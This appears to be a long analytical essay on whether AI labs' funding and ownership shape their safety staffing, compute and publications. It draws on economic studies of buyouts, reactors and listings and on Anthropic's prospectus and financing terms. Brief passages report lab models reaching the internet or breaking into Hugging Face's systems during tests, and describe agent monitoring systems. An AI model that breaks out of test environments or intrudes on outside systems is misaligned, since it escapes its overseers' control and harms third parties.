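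With this method, Gupta and colleagues found that entering a private equity home raised the chance of death during the stay or the next 90 days by about two percentage points, or 11% of the average. They calculate that this implies about 22,500 additional deaths over twelve years. The estimate would be wrong if relative distance affected deaths in some other way, for example if private equity firms bought homes in places where older people's health was about to decline. Controlling for local incomes and poverty barely changed the result, but the method doesn't fully remove the bias that arises because investors choose which homes to buy.

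This is also the only study here that shows how new owners changed the mix of staff. After a buyout, nursing assistants and practical nurses, who provide most of the daily care, worked about 3% fewer hours per patient, while registered nurses, who have the most training, worked 10% more. Total nursing hours fell by only 1.2%. Regulators use the availability of registered nurses to decide whether a home may receive Medicare payments, so owners had good reason not to cut those nurses' hours. Anyone who had counted only registered nurses would have concluded that care had improved. These staffing figures come from comparing homes before and after buyouts, without the distance method.

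Workers did better than patients under private equity. In *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020) followed workplaces for four years before and after private equity firms bought their listed parent companies, in deals between 1997 and 2007. They matched each workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same industry that had not been bought out. Annual injuries at the bought-out workplaces fell by 0.74 to 1.00 per 100 employees relative to the matched workplaces, or 11.1% to 15.0% of the pre-buyout rate.

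Surprise inspections also found fewer violations after buyouts, which suggests that the drop in reported injuries wasn't just underreporting. Executives told Cohn and colleagues that the new owners collected more information and monitored operations more closely. The comparison still assumes that, without the buyouts, safety at the purchased companies would have changed as it did at the matched ones. Private equity firms look for companies they can improve, and they might have picked some that were about to become safer anyway.

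The two buyout studies' findings are more consistent on debt. Injuries fell less after buyouts that used more borrowed money, although Cohn and colleagues had debt figures for only some of the deals. In the nursing homes, interest payments more than tripled, and quality declined mainly in homes with higher liabilities. Private equity ownership may therefore combine better management with debt that harms safety.

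When American states restructured their electricity markets, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent power producers. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared these reactors before and after they were sold with reactors that were not sold. She found that safety improved and the reactors generated more electricity, although some policymakers had feared that the buyers would neglect safety. As Hausman explained in *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), managers in a competitive market have an interest in avoiding safety incidents, since a reactor that has shut down sells no electricity.

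Her measures included fires, serious enforcement action by the regulator and "initiating events" (unplanned emergency shutdowns). Such events are rare, and in a summary for LSE (2014) she described her estimates as noisy. *Market Deregulation and Nuclear Safety* later corrected several problems in the data and methods of this line of research. The effect on shutdowns became much smaller, and without the 2008 and 2009 data it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. So the evidence that profit-seeking owners did no obvious harm is stronger than the evidence that they made reactors safer.

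### Why the results differ

Private equity firms made nursing homes more dangerous and other workplaces safer, so the type of owner alone can't explain the results. How much an accident costs the owner probably matters more.

| Study | Who is harmed | What poor safety costs the owner | Safety under the new owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Patients, who can rarely judge the care | Little, because public programmes provide about 75% of revenue at rates unrelated to quality | 11% more deaths |
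| Cohn and colleagues | Employees | Fines, lawsuits, lost working time and possibly higher wages | 11–15% fewer injuries |
| Hausman | Staff and, in a severe accident, the public | Lost electricity sales and action by the regulator | Probably no worse, possibly better |

Nursing-home patients may be too ill to compare homes, and earlier research found that demand hardly responds to published quality ratings, so an owner can cut daily care without losing many customers. The fall in ratings after buyouts came entirely from homes that relied more than most on Medicare revenue. These findings fit the theory that non-profits exist because buyers can't check quality, although Gupta and colleagues compared private equity only with other for-profit owners. *Private Equity's Impact on Nursing Home Quality* (Tradeoffs, 2021) reports that many earlier studies found worse care in for-profit homes than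 in non-profit ones. Most of those studies compared existing homes, which could also differ in their patients and locations.

Regulation can limit how far owners cut, as it seems to have done for registered nurses. It may also affect reactors' safety before they open. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors whose operating licences took longer to review later had fewer reportable safety events, after allowing for many other differences. If careful review caused this, some of the safety Hausman measured came from decisions regulators made long before the sales. Liability rules also applied regardless of who owned the reactor. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) reports that federal law required commercial plants to maintain about $660 million in insurance.

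The effect of a change in ownership also depends on the previous owner. Price-regulated utilities may have had little to gain from running a reactor more reliably, so a profit motive could strengthen the incentive to do so. The nursing homes already had profit-seeking owners, and the buyouts added debt and a deadline for selling. Each study compares only two particular kinds of owner, and none compares a donor-funded research organisation with one that has investors.

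### Going public

Listing on a stock exchange changes a company's owners without handing it to a single buyer. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) studied how this affects research by comparing companies that filed to go public and did so with companies that filed and then withdrew. Comparing companies before and after listing would have been misleading, because companies often list just after a breakthrough and would probably produce less remarkable work afterwards anyway. But the companies that withdrew might have been weaker, so Bernstein needed a factor that affected the decision to list or withdraw and was unrelated to the quality of their research.

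Bernstein used movements in the NASDAQ index during the two months after a company filed to go public. More companies withdraw their filings when the market falls in that period, so two similar companies that file in the same year may end up with different owners because one filed just before a bad month. He compared the later research of companies that filed before good and bad markets, and attributed the difference to the listings that the market had encouraged or prevented.

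An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that 90% of companies go public after a good market and 70% after a bad one, and that over the next five years other patents cite the first group's patents 6.4 times each on average and the second group's 7.2 times. The market changed ownership for only 20% of companies, so the effect of going public is

(6.4 − 7.2) / (0.9 − 0.7) = −4 citations per patent

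If a company that stayed private would have averaged 10 citations, going public cut the figure by 40%.

Bernstein found a fall of that size in the real data, where he measured the novelty of research by its citations. The number of patents did not change. His 2011 draft had put the fall at 50%, so the exact figure depends somewhat on the analysis. The method also assumes that a two-month market movement affects research years later only by changing whether the company lists. A falling market could violate this assumption if it also made other funding harder to find for a long time. Bernstein checked by looking at two-month movements outside the filing period, which could no longer affect the decision to list, and found no link with later research.

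After listing, key inventors also became more likely to leave, and the work of those who stayed became less novel. The companies attracted new inventors and bought other businesses for their technology. Within five years, purchased patents made up almost a third of the companies' total. Bernstein found some support for the idea that managers of listed companies avoid unusual projects because a failure could damage their careers. Another possibility is that the new money let companies concentrate on selling what they had already invented.

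Two other studies suggest that a stock market listing can also affect safety. Gilje and Wittry (2022), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, found that American coal mines became more dangerous under publicly listed owners, mainly where productivity rose most. This trade-off between productivity and safety was concentrated where the previous private owner had strong local ties, and where shareholders probably found it hard to judge what managers were doing. Cohn and colleagues found that injuries fell after buyouts took listed companies private. The fall was larger at companies that many analysts followed or whose large investors traded often. Buyouts of companies that were already private brought no clear change. This pattern would make sense if pressure for short-term results had been holding back safety, but Cohn and colleagues call that conclusion speculative because listed and private companies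 differ in many other ways.

### Whether the findings apply to AI labs

Companies in these industries usually employ or serve the people they endanger. Workers can demand more pay for dangerous jobs, and passengers can choose another airline. Cohn and Wardlaw estimated, very roughly, that each additional workplace injury cost a company about $99,000 of its market value. Many of the people AI could harm are neither employees nor customers of a lab. The encouraging results from buyouts and reactors are therefore most relevant to failures that a lab's customers would notice, such as an AI system deleting their files. For harm to outsiders, the nursing homes are probably a better guide, because the people at risk there also had little power to penalize the owner.

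AI accidents are also too rare and too poorly defined for a similar study. Rose had 726 yearly observations of airlines, covering about 980 accidents at an average of 1.35 each, and her main estimate was still imprecise. If each of the six labs in the earlier table had one serious accident a year, it would take more than 160 years to reach that total. Airlines at least had a legal definition of an accident, based on death, serious injury or substantial damage to an aircraft. Less serious incidents are easier to overlook or leave out, and Rose found that large airlines reported more of them when profits were higher. She warned that differences in reporting could distort such figures. A lab that hired more safety researchers might likewise discover more failures and appear less safe.

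AI regulation is new, but inspectors of airlines, reactors and nursing homes had decades before these studies to settle what to check and when to impose penalties. This probably limited the damage from a change of owner, so the same financial pressure might have a larger effect in an AI lab. But if new rules counted only the people who test models before release, a lab short of money might protect those jobs and cut research on less immediate dangers, much as nursing homes added registered nurses and cut assistants' hours.

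The debt studies describe companies with too little money, whereas the largest labs have recently raised tens of billions of dollars at a time. The studies are therefore more useful for predicting what would happen if investors lost interest in the labs. Injuries responded more strongly to changes in cash at companies with more debt, and large purchase commitments could make a lab similarly sensitive to changes in cash. The effect of a stock market listing may also depend on who controls the votes. Career worries should influence managers less at Anthropic, where the founders hold just over half of the votes on ordinary matters, than at a company whose shareholders can easily replace them.

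Safety researchers can leave more easily than most of the workers in these studies because rival labs want their skills. This gives managers an incentive to keep them satisfied, which owners of coal mines and nursing homes may not have had. But the inventors Bernstein studied were also valuable, and many of the best left after their companies went public. A lab could therefore lose experienced safety researchers after a change in funding without cutting any posts. If it replaced them with newcomers, its headcount would stay the same while the quality of the work fell, just as the companies Bernstein studied kept producing as many patents, but less original ones.

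## Counts of safety staff, computing power and publications

The public figures on AI labs consist mainly of one outside estimate of headcount at four companies, one week of compute data from Anthropic and one small study of what three labs publish. Cohn and Wardlaw, by contrast, could compare injuries at thousands of workplaces. Nobody collected the AI figures to test the effect of funding, but they show roughly how much of a lab's visible effort goes to safety, as long as readers know whether each figure is likely to be too high or too low.

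### Staff

When the large labs declined to tell Olson how many people they had working on safety, she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, for an estimate. The figure mentioned earlier of 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 people, or about 3.4%, comes from her March 2026 column, which Mint reprinted. The estimate covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI.

Glass.ai crawled LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people who did safety-related work. It defined this work broadly, to include trying to align models with human values, keeping models secure and trying to prevent chatbots from worsening users' mental health. It also looked at fellows on temporary contracts, people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", and participants in bug bounty schemes, in which a company pays people who report flaws.

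Some of these choices could make the count too high. Bug bounty participants are often not employees, and a fellow may leave after a few months, although Olson describes all 373 people as working full time. But the count probably misses more people than it wrongly includes. A web crawler can't identify an engineer as safety staff if their profile gives only a generic title and they have never written about safety in public. Olson wrote that the analysis had probably missed relevant staff at each firm.

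Three of the labs told her that the estimates were too low. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams and "not siloed into one function", and that the figure of 119 for its safety staff "materially understates" the number of people whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI. OpenAI said its safety teams were large and growing, and Google DeepMind said its safety team was extensive. xAI did not reply. Anthropic's objection is partly reasonable, since someone who spends three days a week testing a coding product for dangerous behaviour and two days making it faster is hard to classify. However, none of the labs offered a different number, although they have the personnel records that would settle much of the dispute.

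Safety staff would still be a small minority even if Glass.ai had missed many of them. If it found only half, the true share would be 6.8%. The share would reach 20% only if it had found about one in six. If half of the 11,000 employees were researchers and engineers, the 373 safety staff would make up 6.8% of that group.

A small team can still achieve a lot. Olson mentions that DeepMind employs about 4,000 people, but a core group of about a dozen did most of its work on protein folding, which won a Nobel Prize. Staff counts are therefore a better measure of hiring priorities than of the quality or influence of research.

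The column gives a separate figure only for Anthropic, 119 people, which leaves 254 for the other three labs together. Anthropic's workforce was growing too fast for its safety share to be a reliable basis for ranking it against its rivals. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, the company had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026. Dividing 119 by these totals gives safety shares of 12.7% and 2.2%. If the workforce grew by the same percentage every month, Anthropic had about 3,100 employees when the column appeared, and the share was 3.8%. If it added the same number of people every month, it had almost 4,000, and the share was 3.0%.

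The 3.4% average for all four labs lies between those two estimates. The count is therefore no evidence that Anthropic, whose founders presented it as more safety-focused than OpenAI, had a larger share of safety staff than its competitors. It is not good evidence that the shares were equal either, because if Anthropic spreads safety work through its teams more than other labs do, Glass.ai will have missed a larger part of Anthropic's safety work.

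The number of safety staff can also change quickly for reasons unrelated to funding. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had reached the internet or other systems during security tests. A month later it said it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. If all of them met Glass.ai's definition, which includes keeping models secure, they would have raised the March figure from 119 to about 270. Someone who counted Anthropic's safety staff only in March and December might have concluded that the November listing more than doubled the team.

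Other ways of counting have different weaknesses. A company can count people whom outsiders can't identify, but it also chooses its own definition of the work, as Microsoft did with "responsible AI". Former employees know what their colleagues did, but often only in one part of the company. Team pages and author lists name individuals, but they tend to leave out people who maintain internal tools or work on confidential problems. An estimate from such lists will usually be too low for a secretive lab and more accurate for one that publishes a lot.

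Job advertisements are public and dated, so they could help track changes in staffing over time. But they show whom a lab hopes to hire rather than whom it employs. One advertisement may represent ten posts or none, and a lab that struggles to recruit safety researchers will advertise for longer than one that fills its posts quickly. A rise in safety advertisements could mean that the team is growing or that people keep leaving it.

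All headcounts are also becoming less complete measures of research, because AI systems now do much of it. Soni reported for Reuters that about 30,000 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. That is more than five times the number of people the company employed a month later. An agent is not equivalent to a researcher, so the ratio is hard to interpret. But a lab could now expand its safety research considerably by assigning more agents to it, without hiring anyone, and the change would show only in its use of compute.

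### Computing power

The most useful figures on compute come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, days after Amodei had called on the leading labs to coordinate a slowdown. The figures cover how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents and how it allocates compute. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. An auditor could inspect records from chips and data centres, but would find it much harder to check how an employee divided their time between two projects.

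Between 13 and 20 July 2026, about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety research. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that the company considers this estimate conservative because the safety share excludes work that improves both capability and safety, as well as the separate compute that runs its safety classifiers.

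Soni describes the rule for mixed work more precisely, saying that Anthropic counted compute as capability work where it advanced safety and capability equally. The choice of rule can matter as much for compute as for headcounts. Suppose a lab uses 100 units of research compute, of which 6 go to safety, 14 serve both purposes equally and 80 go to capability. Anthropic's rule gives a safety share of 6%, the opposite rule gives 20%, and leaving the mixed work out of the total gives 7%. The lab's press office and a critic could each choose a defensible rule and publish figures that differ by a factor of three.

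Safety classifiers are programs that check users' requests or a model's answers and block dangerous ones. A measure of research can reasonably leave them out because they run whenever customers use the model, but they are still part of what a lab spends on safety. If customers send twice as many requests, the classifiers need roughly twice as much compute. A lab funded by sales will therefore spend more on this kind of safety as it grows, even if its managers give safety no more thought, while its budget for research on future dangers may stay the same.

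News reports disagree about another of Anthropic's figures, about 12%. Soni, IT之家 and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* take it to be the share of AI-run research that went to safety. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that between 6% and 12% of computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. That fits the same arithmetic but describes a narrower activity. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead reported that AI-driven research used 12% of all research compute, in which case the figure would not measure safety work. Most of the reports support reading 12% as a safety share, and the disagreement doesn't affect the 6% figure.

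If 12% is a safety share, AI-driven research at Anthropic used more of its compute on safety than the rest of its research did. Suppose that AI-driven work used a quarter of the total. Safety must then have received 4% of the remaining compute to produce the overall average:

0.25 × 12% + 0.75 × 4% = 6%

Very large training runs use a lot of compute. If they fall mostly outside the AI-driven part, they would lower the safety share of the remaining compute, so a lower share there doesn't necessarily mean that people at Anthropic care less about safety than its agents do.

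One week is also a small sample because labs start and stop training runs. If the total includes those runs, the same safety projects might use 4% of research compute in one week and 10% in another. Safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, as Anthropic pointed out, and some of it relies mainly on human expertise, so the 6% may understate how much effort goes to safety. The 6% also can't be compared with Glass.ai's 3.4%, which divides safety staff by all employees, including those who have nothing to do with research.

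OpenAI has published a larger number, but it measures the compute added by safety monitoring. In August 2026, after its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and introduced a monitoring system for its riskiest work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that the system adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for this, so the company bears the cost.

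The two percentages can't be compared directly, because Anthropic's 6% is a share of all its research compute, while OpenAI's 20% is the extra compute it uses to monitor an unstated part of its work. If a lab uses 1,000 units of compute and monitors tasks that use 100 of them, a 20% overhead adds 20 units, or about 2% of the new total. Monitoring everything would add 200 units, or about 17%. The activities also differ, since monitoring is meant to catch misbehaviour by existing models, while safety research also looks for ways to make later models behave better. Anthropic has a monitoring system too, which checks every action its research agents take and blocked about one in 47,000 of their decisions in August. OpenAI's monitoring overhead is separate from the 20% of compute it promised to a safety team in 2023.

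A full account of a lab's compute would prevent some of this confusion. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an illustrative example in which a lab uses 64% of its compute for capability research, 4% for other research, 4% for safeguard classifiers and 19% to serve customers, while 7% is idle. If all of the "other research" is safety research, the same lab can truthfully publish any of these figures:

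| What the lab reports | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research as a share of all compute | 4 / 100 | 4% |
| Safety research as a share of research compute | 4 / 68 | 5.9% |
| Safety research and classifiers as a share of all compute | 8 / 100 | 8% |
| Safety research and classifiers as a share of those two plus capability research | 8 / 72 | 11.1% |

A lab that wanted to seem more careful after a funding round could nearly triple its reported share by switching from the first measure to the last.

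### Publications

Outsiders can study publications without a lab's help. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety? (2026)* covers 59 blog posts from OpenAI between 2016 and 2025, 86 from Anthropic between 2021 and 2025, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which begins in 2023. An AI model used each title to estimate the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The study then classed each item as safety or not and fitted a smooth curve to each lab's safety share over time.

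The share rose at OpenAI and, slightly, at DeepMind, but fell steadily at Anthropic. The study calls this decline its biggest surprise. It concludes that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from its output around 2023, and that someone who judged the labs only by their recent publications might rank Anthropic level with OpenAI.

That conclusion depends on which pages the study searched. The 86 posts came from Anthropic's main site, but Anthropic publishes many of its safety results only on a separate website for alignment research. The study therefore left out work on detecting dishonest answers and on testing whether a model's written reasoning matches its real reasons. If Anthropic put more of its safety research on the separate site as that site grew, the share of safety posts on the main site would fall even if the company did more safety research every year. The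 study also suggests that the share could have fallen without any cut in safety research because the teams behind products such as Claude Code began to announce more of their work.

The three collections also contain different kinds of writing. DeepMind's index lists papers, including much scientific work that has little to do with chatbots, which lowers its safety share. OpenAI and Anthropic choose what to put on a company blog, and OpenAI seems more selective. The study counts a short post and a year-long project by thirty people as one item each. It also relies on titles, which may not show that an apparently technical paper deals with safety.

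The numbers are also small. Anthropic's 86 posts average about 17 a year. If half of them are about safety, the standard error for a single year is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 17, or about 12 percentage points, and the 90% confidence interval runs from roughly 30% to 70%. OpenAI averages only six posts a year, so its interval would be wider. Fitting a curve through all the years reduces this uncertainty, but the labs' intervals still overlapped or nearly overlapped.

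Secrecy probably causes the largest error. Labs seldom publish research that would help a rival build a better frontier model, but they lose little by publishing most safety research and may improve their reputation. Safety therefore probably makes up a far larger share of their publications than of their work on those models. Commercial pressure could widen the gap, because a lab with more to lose from imitation might publish less of its capability research. The safety share of its publications would then rise even if it had moved staff away from safety.

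Permission to publish can also depend on who owns the lab. Safety researchers at DeepMind told the study's author that they found it harder to get resources or approval for publication. This is hearsay from a few people, but if Alphabet does restrict safety papers more than an independent lab would, DeepMind's publication count will understate its safety research. A difference in publication counts between a lab with a parent company and one with outside investors could therefore come entirely from their publishing rules.

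### The labs side by side

The table below arranges these measurements by the way each lab was funded at the time.

| Lab | Funding | Safety staff, March 2026 | Compute for safety | Safety share of publications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Venture and strategic investors, customers | Part of a total of 254 for three labs | Monitoring adds about 20% to the work it covers | Rising |
| Anthropic | Venture and strategic investors, customers; not yet listed | 119 | About 6% of research compute in one week | Falling on its main site |
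| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's budget | Part of the 254 | No figure | Rising slightly |
| xAI | SpaceX's budget | Part of the 254 | No figure | Not studied |
| Meta | Mostly advertising revenue | Not counted | No figure | Not studied |
| Allen Institute for AI | Gifts and research grants | Not counted | No figure | Not studied |

There are no measurements for the donor-funded lab, so these figures can't show whether donors support a larger share of safety staff than investors do. There is also no separate staff count for any lab that belongs to a parent company. Anthropic and OpenAI had similar funding sources, so comparing them is a poor way to study the effect of different sources.

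Even complete figures for all these labs would be weak evidence about the effect of funding, because there are so few labs. Accurate safety shares for the four labs in Glass.ai's count might show both independent labs ranking above the two with parent companies. If funding had no effect and every order were equally likely, this result would still occur one time in six, because there are six ways to choose which two of the four labs rank highest. With three labs of each kind, all three independent labs would rank above the others by chance one time in twenty. The Allen Institute, as the only donor-funded lab among six, would rank first by chance one time in six.

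These odds are too generous because the labs aren't independent cases: they share investors and hire from one another. Their founders also chose how to fund them. Amodei and colleagues left OpenAI after deciding that it had become too commercial, and people with that view would probably have hired safety researchers under almost any legal form. If Anthropic does have more safety researchers, it would be hard to separate the effect of its structure from the effect of the beliefs that led its founders to design it that way.

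Grouping funders under a broad label such as "strategic investor" can also hide any effect that comes from their control over a lab. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its listing, states that strategic business partners mainly hold a class of shares with no vote except where the law requires one. A cloud company with such shares may have much less influence than one with the same financial stake and a seat on the board.

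Data from a few labs can still disprove a general claim. Even if Glass.ai missed four out of five safety staff at Anthropic, safety staff would have made up less than a fifth of the company in March 2026 on either estimate of its workforce. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that a public benefit corporation with a safety mission will naturally devote most of its people to safety, unless Anthropic counts a large part of its product work as safety.

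The publication trends are very weak evidence against the claim that investors' money always reduces the share of safety research. OpenAI and Anthropic both raised large sums from venture and strategic investors in the years the study covers, yet the safety share of publications rose at one and fell at the other. If publications tracked research well, something else would also have to affect the share. But Anthropic's separate website could explain much of the difference.

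Comparing a lab with its own past is more promising. Glass.ai's count and Anthropic's compute figures describe the company before it sold shares to the public, so they could serve as a baseline if someone repeated the measurements with the same methods over the next few years. A fall in the figures would still have several possible explanations, including the end of the security work that followed the July incidents, but the founders and stated mission would at least be the same.

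### Data that would allow a test

A proper test of whether funding affects the staff split would need yearly counts under one definition, starting at least two or three years before a change in funding. Labs often prepare for a funding round well in advance, so a count taken a month before may already reflect some of its effect. Each lab would need to report safety, capability and dual-use staff separately, in full-time equivalents, along with its total number of researchers and engineers, so that readers could count dual-use staff on either side. Counts of hires, transfers and departures would show whether a smaller safety share came from people leaving or from faster growth elsewhere. Researchers would also need the date of each funding deal and the rights it gave to investors.

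Yearly counts would make it possible to use the difference-in-differences method from the studies of workplace injuries. Suppose that a lab's safety share falls from 10% to 7% after it goes public, while the average at similar labs that stay private falls from 9% to 8%. The estimated effect of going public is

(7 − 10) − (8 − 9) = −2 percentage points

The estimate would be wrong if something else happened to the listed lab in the same year. Ten years of data from one lab would not solve this problem, because the lab would still have gone public only once. Researchers would need more labs, including smaller ones and those outside the United States. With six labs of each kind, there are 924 ways to fill the top six places, so a perfect split would be much harder to explain by chance.

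A method in Anthropic's report could answer the company's objection to Glass.ai's count. To estimate how much research Claude was doing, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026. It grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, and Claude then assessed how far AI had taken over each kind of task. A lab could instead classify a similar sample by purpose, which would capture safety work by people without safety titles, such as engineers on product teams. Business Today notes the risk of relying on AI to evaluate work that AI has produced, so people outside the lab would have to check part of the sample by hand.

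Proposals for compute data are more advanced, although their purpose is to slow AI development. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much compute they use for capability research, safety research and serving customers, with independent auditors verifying the figures. Anthropic has said it will give outside evaluators access to internal systems and data so they can monitor its measurements. IT之家 reports that the company still regards its metrics as prototypes and that labs have no common method for comparing them.

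A common way of classifying AI work, designed for slowing AI development, might not suit a study of funding. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) deliberately err towards labelling too much work as capability, because companies might otherwise disguise capability work as something else. They also treat activities that need little compute as negligible. Both choices make sense for limiting capability research, but in a study of staffing they would understate safety work and overlook researchers who spend most of their time thinking, writing or interviewing users.

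Labs would also have a reason to stretch any definition once investors, regulators or job applicants began to compare the results. A lab could rename a product-testing team and report more safety staff the next year. Auditors could limit this by also applying each year's definition to a sample of the previous year's tasks. If the new definition counted more of those tasks as safety work than the old one had, some of the reported growth would come from relabeling.

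## Financing terms and debt: what investors and lenders can require

Contracts show what a lab has promised its funders, even when outsiders don't know how many safety staff it employs. Anthropic had to publish many of its promises before its listing in November 2026, while outsiders know OpenAI's mostly from announcements and press reports. None of the terms that the companies or the press have described mentions safety staff, so any effect on hiring is indirect. A term can push a lab to change its legal form, reward it for revenue, tie up its money in compute or make its next loan more expensive, and managers then decide whom to hire.

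### Conversion terms at OpenAI

Investors in OpenAI's $6.6 billion round of late 2024 could treat their money as debt if the company did not change its legal structure within two years. In 2025, SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, agreed to lead a $40 billion investment that could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year. OpenAI completed the change in October 2025, so neither condition still applies.

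Both conditions concerned OpenAI's legal form, and the company could have met them with any number of safety researchers. But keeping its existing form would have been very expensive. If a researcher costs $2 million a year (an invented figure), the $20 billion at stake in SoftBank's deal would pay for 1,000 researchers for ten years. The restructuring also removed the cap on investors' profits, which gave them more to gain from growth. If the conditions affected staffing, they most likely did so through this incentive. The investors' influence is hard to measure, though, because OpenAI's managers had their own reasons to restructure and might have done so without a deadline.

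### Investors that also supply compute

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes the investors' shares in the labs' equity and revenue, and certain rights to be consulted, to exercise control and to limit the labs' dealings with others. According to Tech Monitor, the labs also had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud services.

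Requiring a lab to spend investment money on the investor's cloud could change its mix of research. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion and the lab must spend $8 billion of it on that company's cloud. Only $2 billion is left for salaries and everything else. A donor or a venture fund might have let the lab spend the whole sum on people. A lab with plenty of compute and little cash would find it easier to expand capability work, which usually needs more compute than safety work. However, the requirement changes nothing if the lab would have bought $8 billion of compute anyway. Anthropic has had more customer demand than it could serve, so it would probably have bought most of the compute without the requirement.

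The FTC also warned that the partnerships could affect other developers' access to compute and engineering talent. Sherwood News' *FTC report scrutinizes OpenAI and Anthropic's partnerships with cloud giants* adds that the agency looked at how the partners shared key employees. The agency was concerned with competition and did not examine how the labs divided their staff between capability and safety.

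Amazon and Google have little formal power over Anthropic's hiring. Their non-voting shares become ordinary voting shares only when sold, as thezvi notes. Neither company could therefore use its shares to vote out a director who wanted a larger safety team. The contracts also cap Amazon's stake at 12%. Their influence comes mainly from the compute they supply. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are investors, customers, suppliers, distributors and competitors at once, and that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that their interests "may not be fully aligned" with its own. If one of them raised its prices or cut its supply, Anthropic would have less compute to divide between customers, training and safety research.

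Some of the suppliers' money arrives in stages. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, in which Cape Fear Advisors summarizes Amazon's quarterly report, Amazon has agreed to a credit facility for Anthropic that becomes available as Amazon delivers compute. Anthropic doesn't have to sell more or release anything sooner to qualify, so this condition gives it no reason to move people out of safety research.

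Other conditions depend on sales. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Broadcom, which makes chips for Anthropic, has agreed to lend it up to $42 billion through convertible notes to help pay the rent on those chips. The interest rate is 9%, but UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports that it rises to 13% if Anthropic misses revenue conditions. Broadcom could then also convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price.

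The interest on these notes adds to the debt instead of requiring cash payments. If Anthropic borrowed $10 billion, it would owe $15.4 billion after five years at 9% and $18.4 billion at 13%. At the discounted price, the $18.4 billion would buy shares worth about $21.7 billion. Missing the revenue conditions would cost Anthropic's existing shareholders a lot, including its founders and staff, without reducing the salary budget in the meantime.

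In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, these revenue conditions would count as a bonus for the task that funders can measure, so they could discourage safety work that reduces sales. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules, according to The Indian Express. That is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. The people who investigate such customers count as safety staff under a broad definition, and the better they do their job, the more revenue Anthropic loses. If its revenue were barely above a target, hiring more investigators could push it below. This risk is smaller while sales grow quickly, and Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026.

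### Why the totals for purchase commitments differ

The latest version of Anthropic's prospectus, dated 10 November, lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to 30 September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). An earlier version gave the total as $895.4 billion.

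Other published totals differ much more, mostly because they count different things. In September, Reuters reported at least $518 billion from a confidential draft, which covered six partners over about a decade. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) gives $542 billion to $567 billion, made up of $417 billion of agreements and $125 billion to $150 billion of reserved capacity that should become available from 2028 to 2031. MarketWatch reported $807 billion, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) notes that this includes spending that may never happen as well as firm commitments. The $900.9 billion total excludes agreements without fixed dollar amounts, which according to Mint could cost another $150 billion to $175 billion and would take the total past $1 trillion.

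For staffing, the size of the total matters less than when the payments fall due and whether Anthropic can cancel them. The public prospectus showed that the payments it owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft, largely regardless of use, had risen to at least $269 billion. In a bad year, closing a research project would not reduce these bills. But either side can cancel Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion, with 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in early 2027. Anthropic could therefore save a great deal by giving up rented chips before it had to dismiss anyone.

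### How tight the commitments are now

Anthropic currently has about $237 billion before fees, more than three times the payments due in the year to September 2027. It held $131.8 billion before its listing, which added about $79.4 billion from new shares, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. It also sold $26 billion of shares privately to suppliers and partners.

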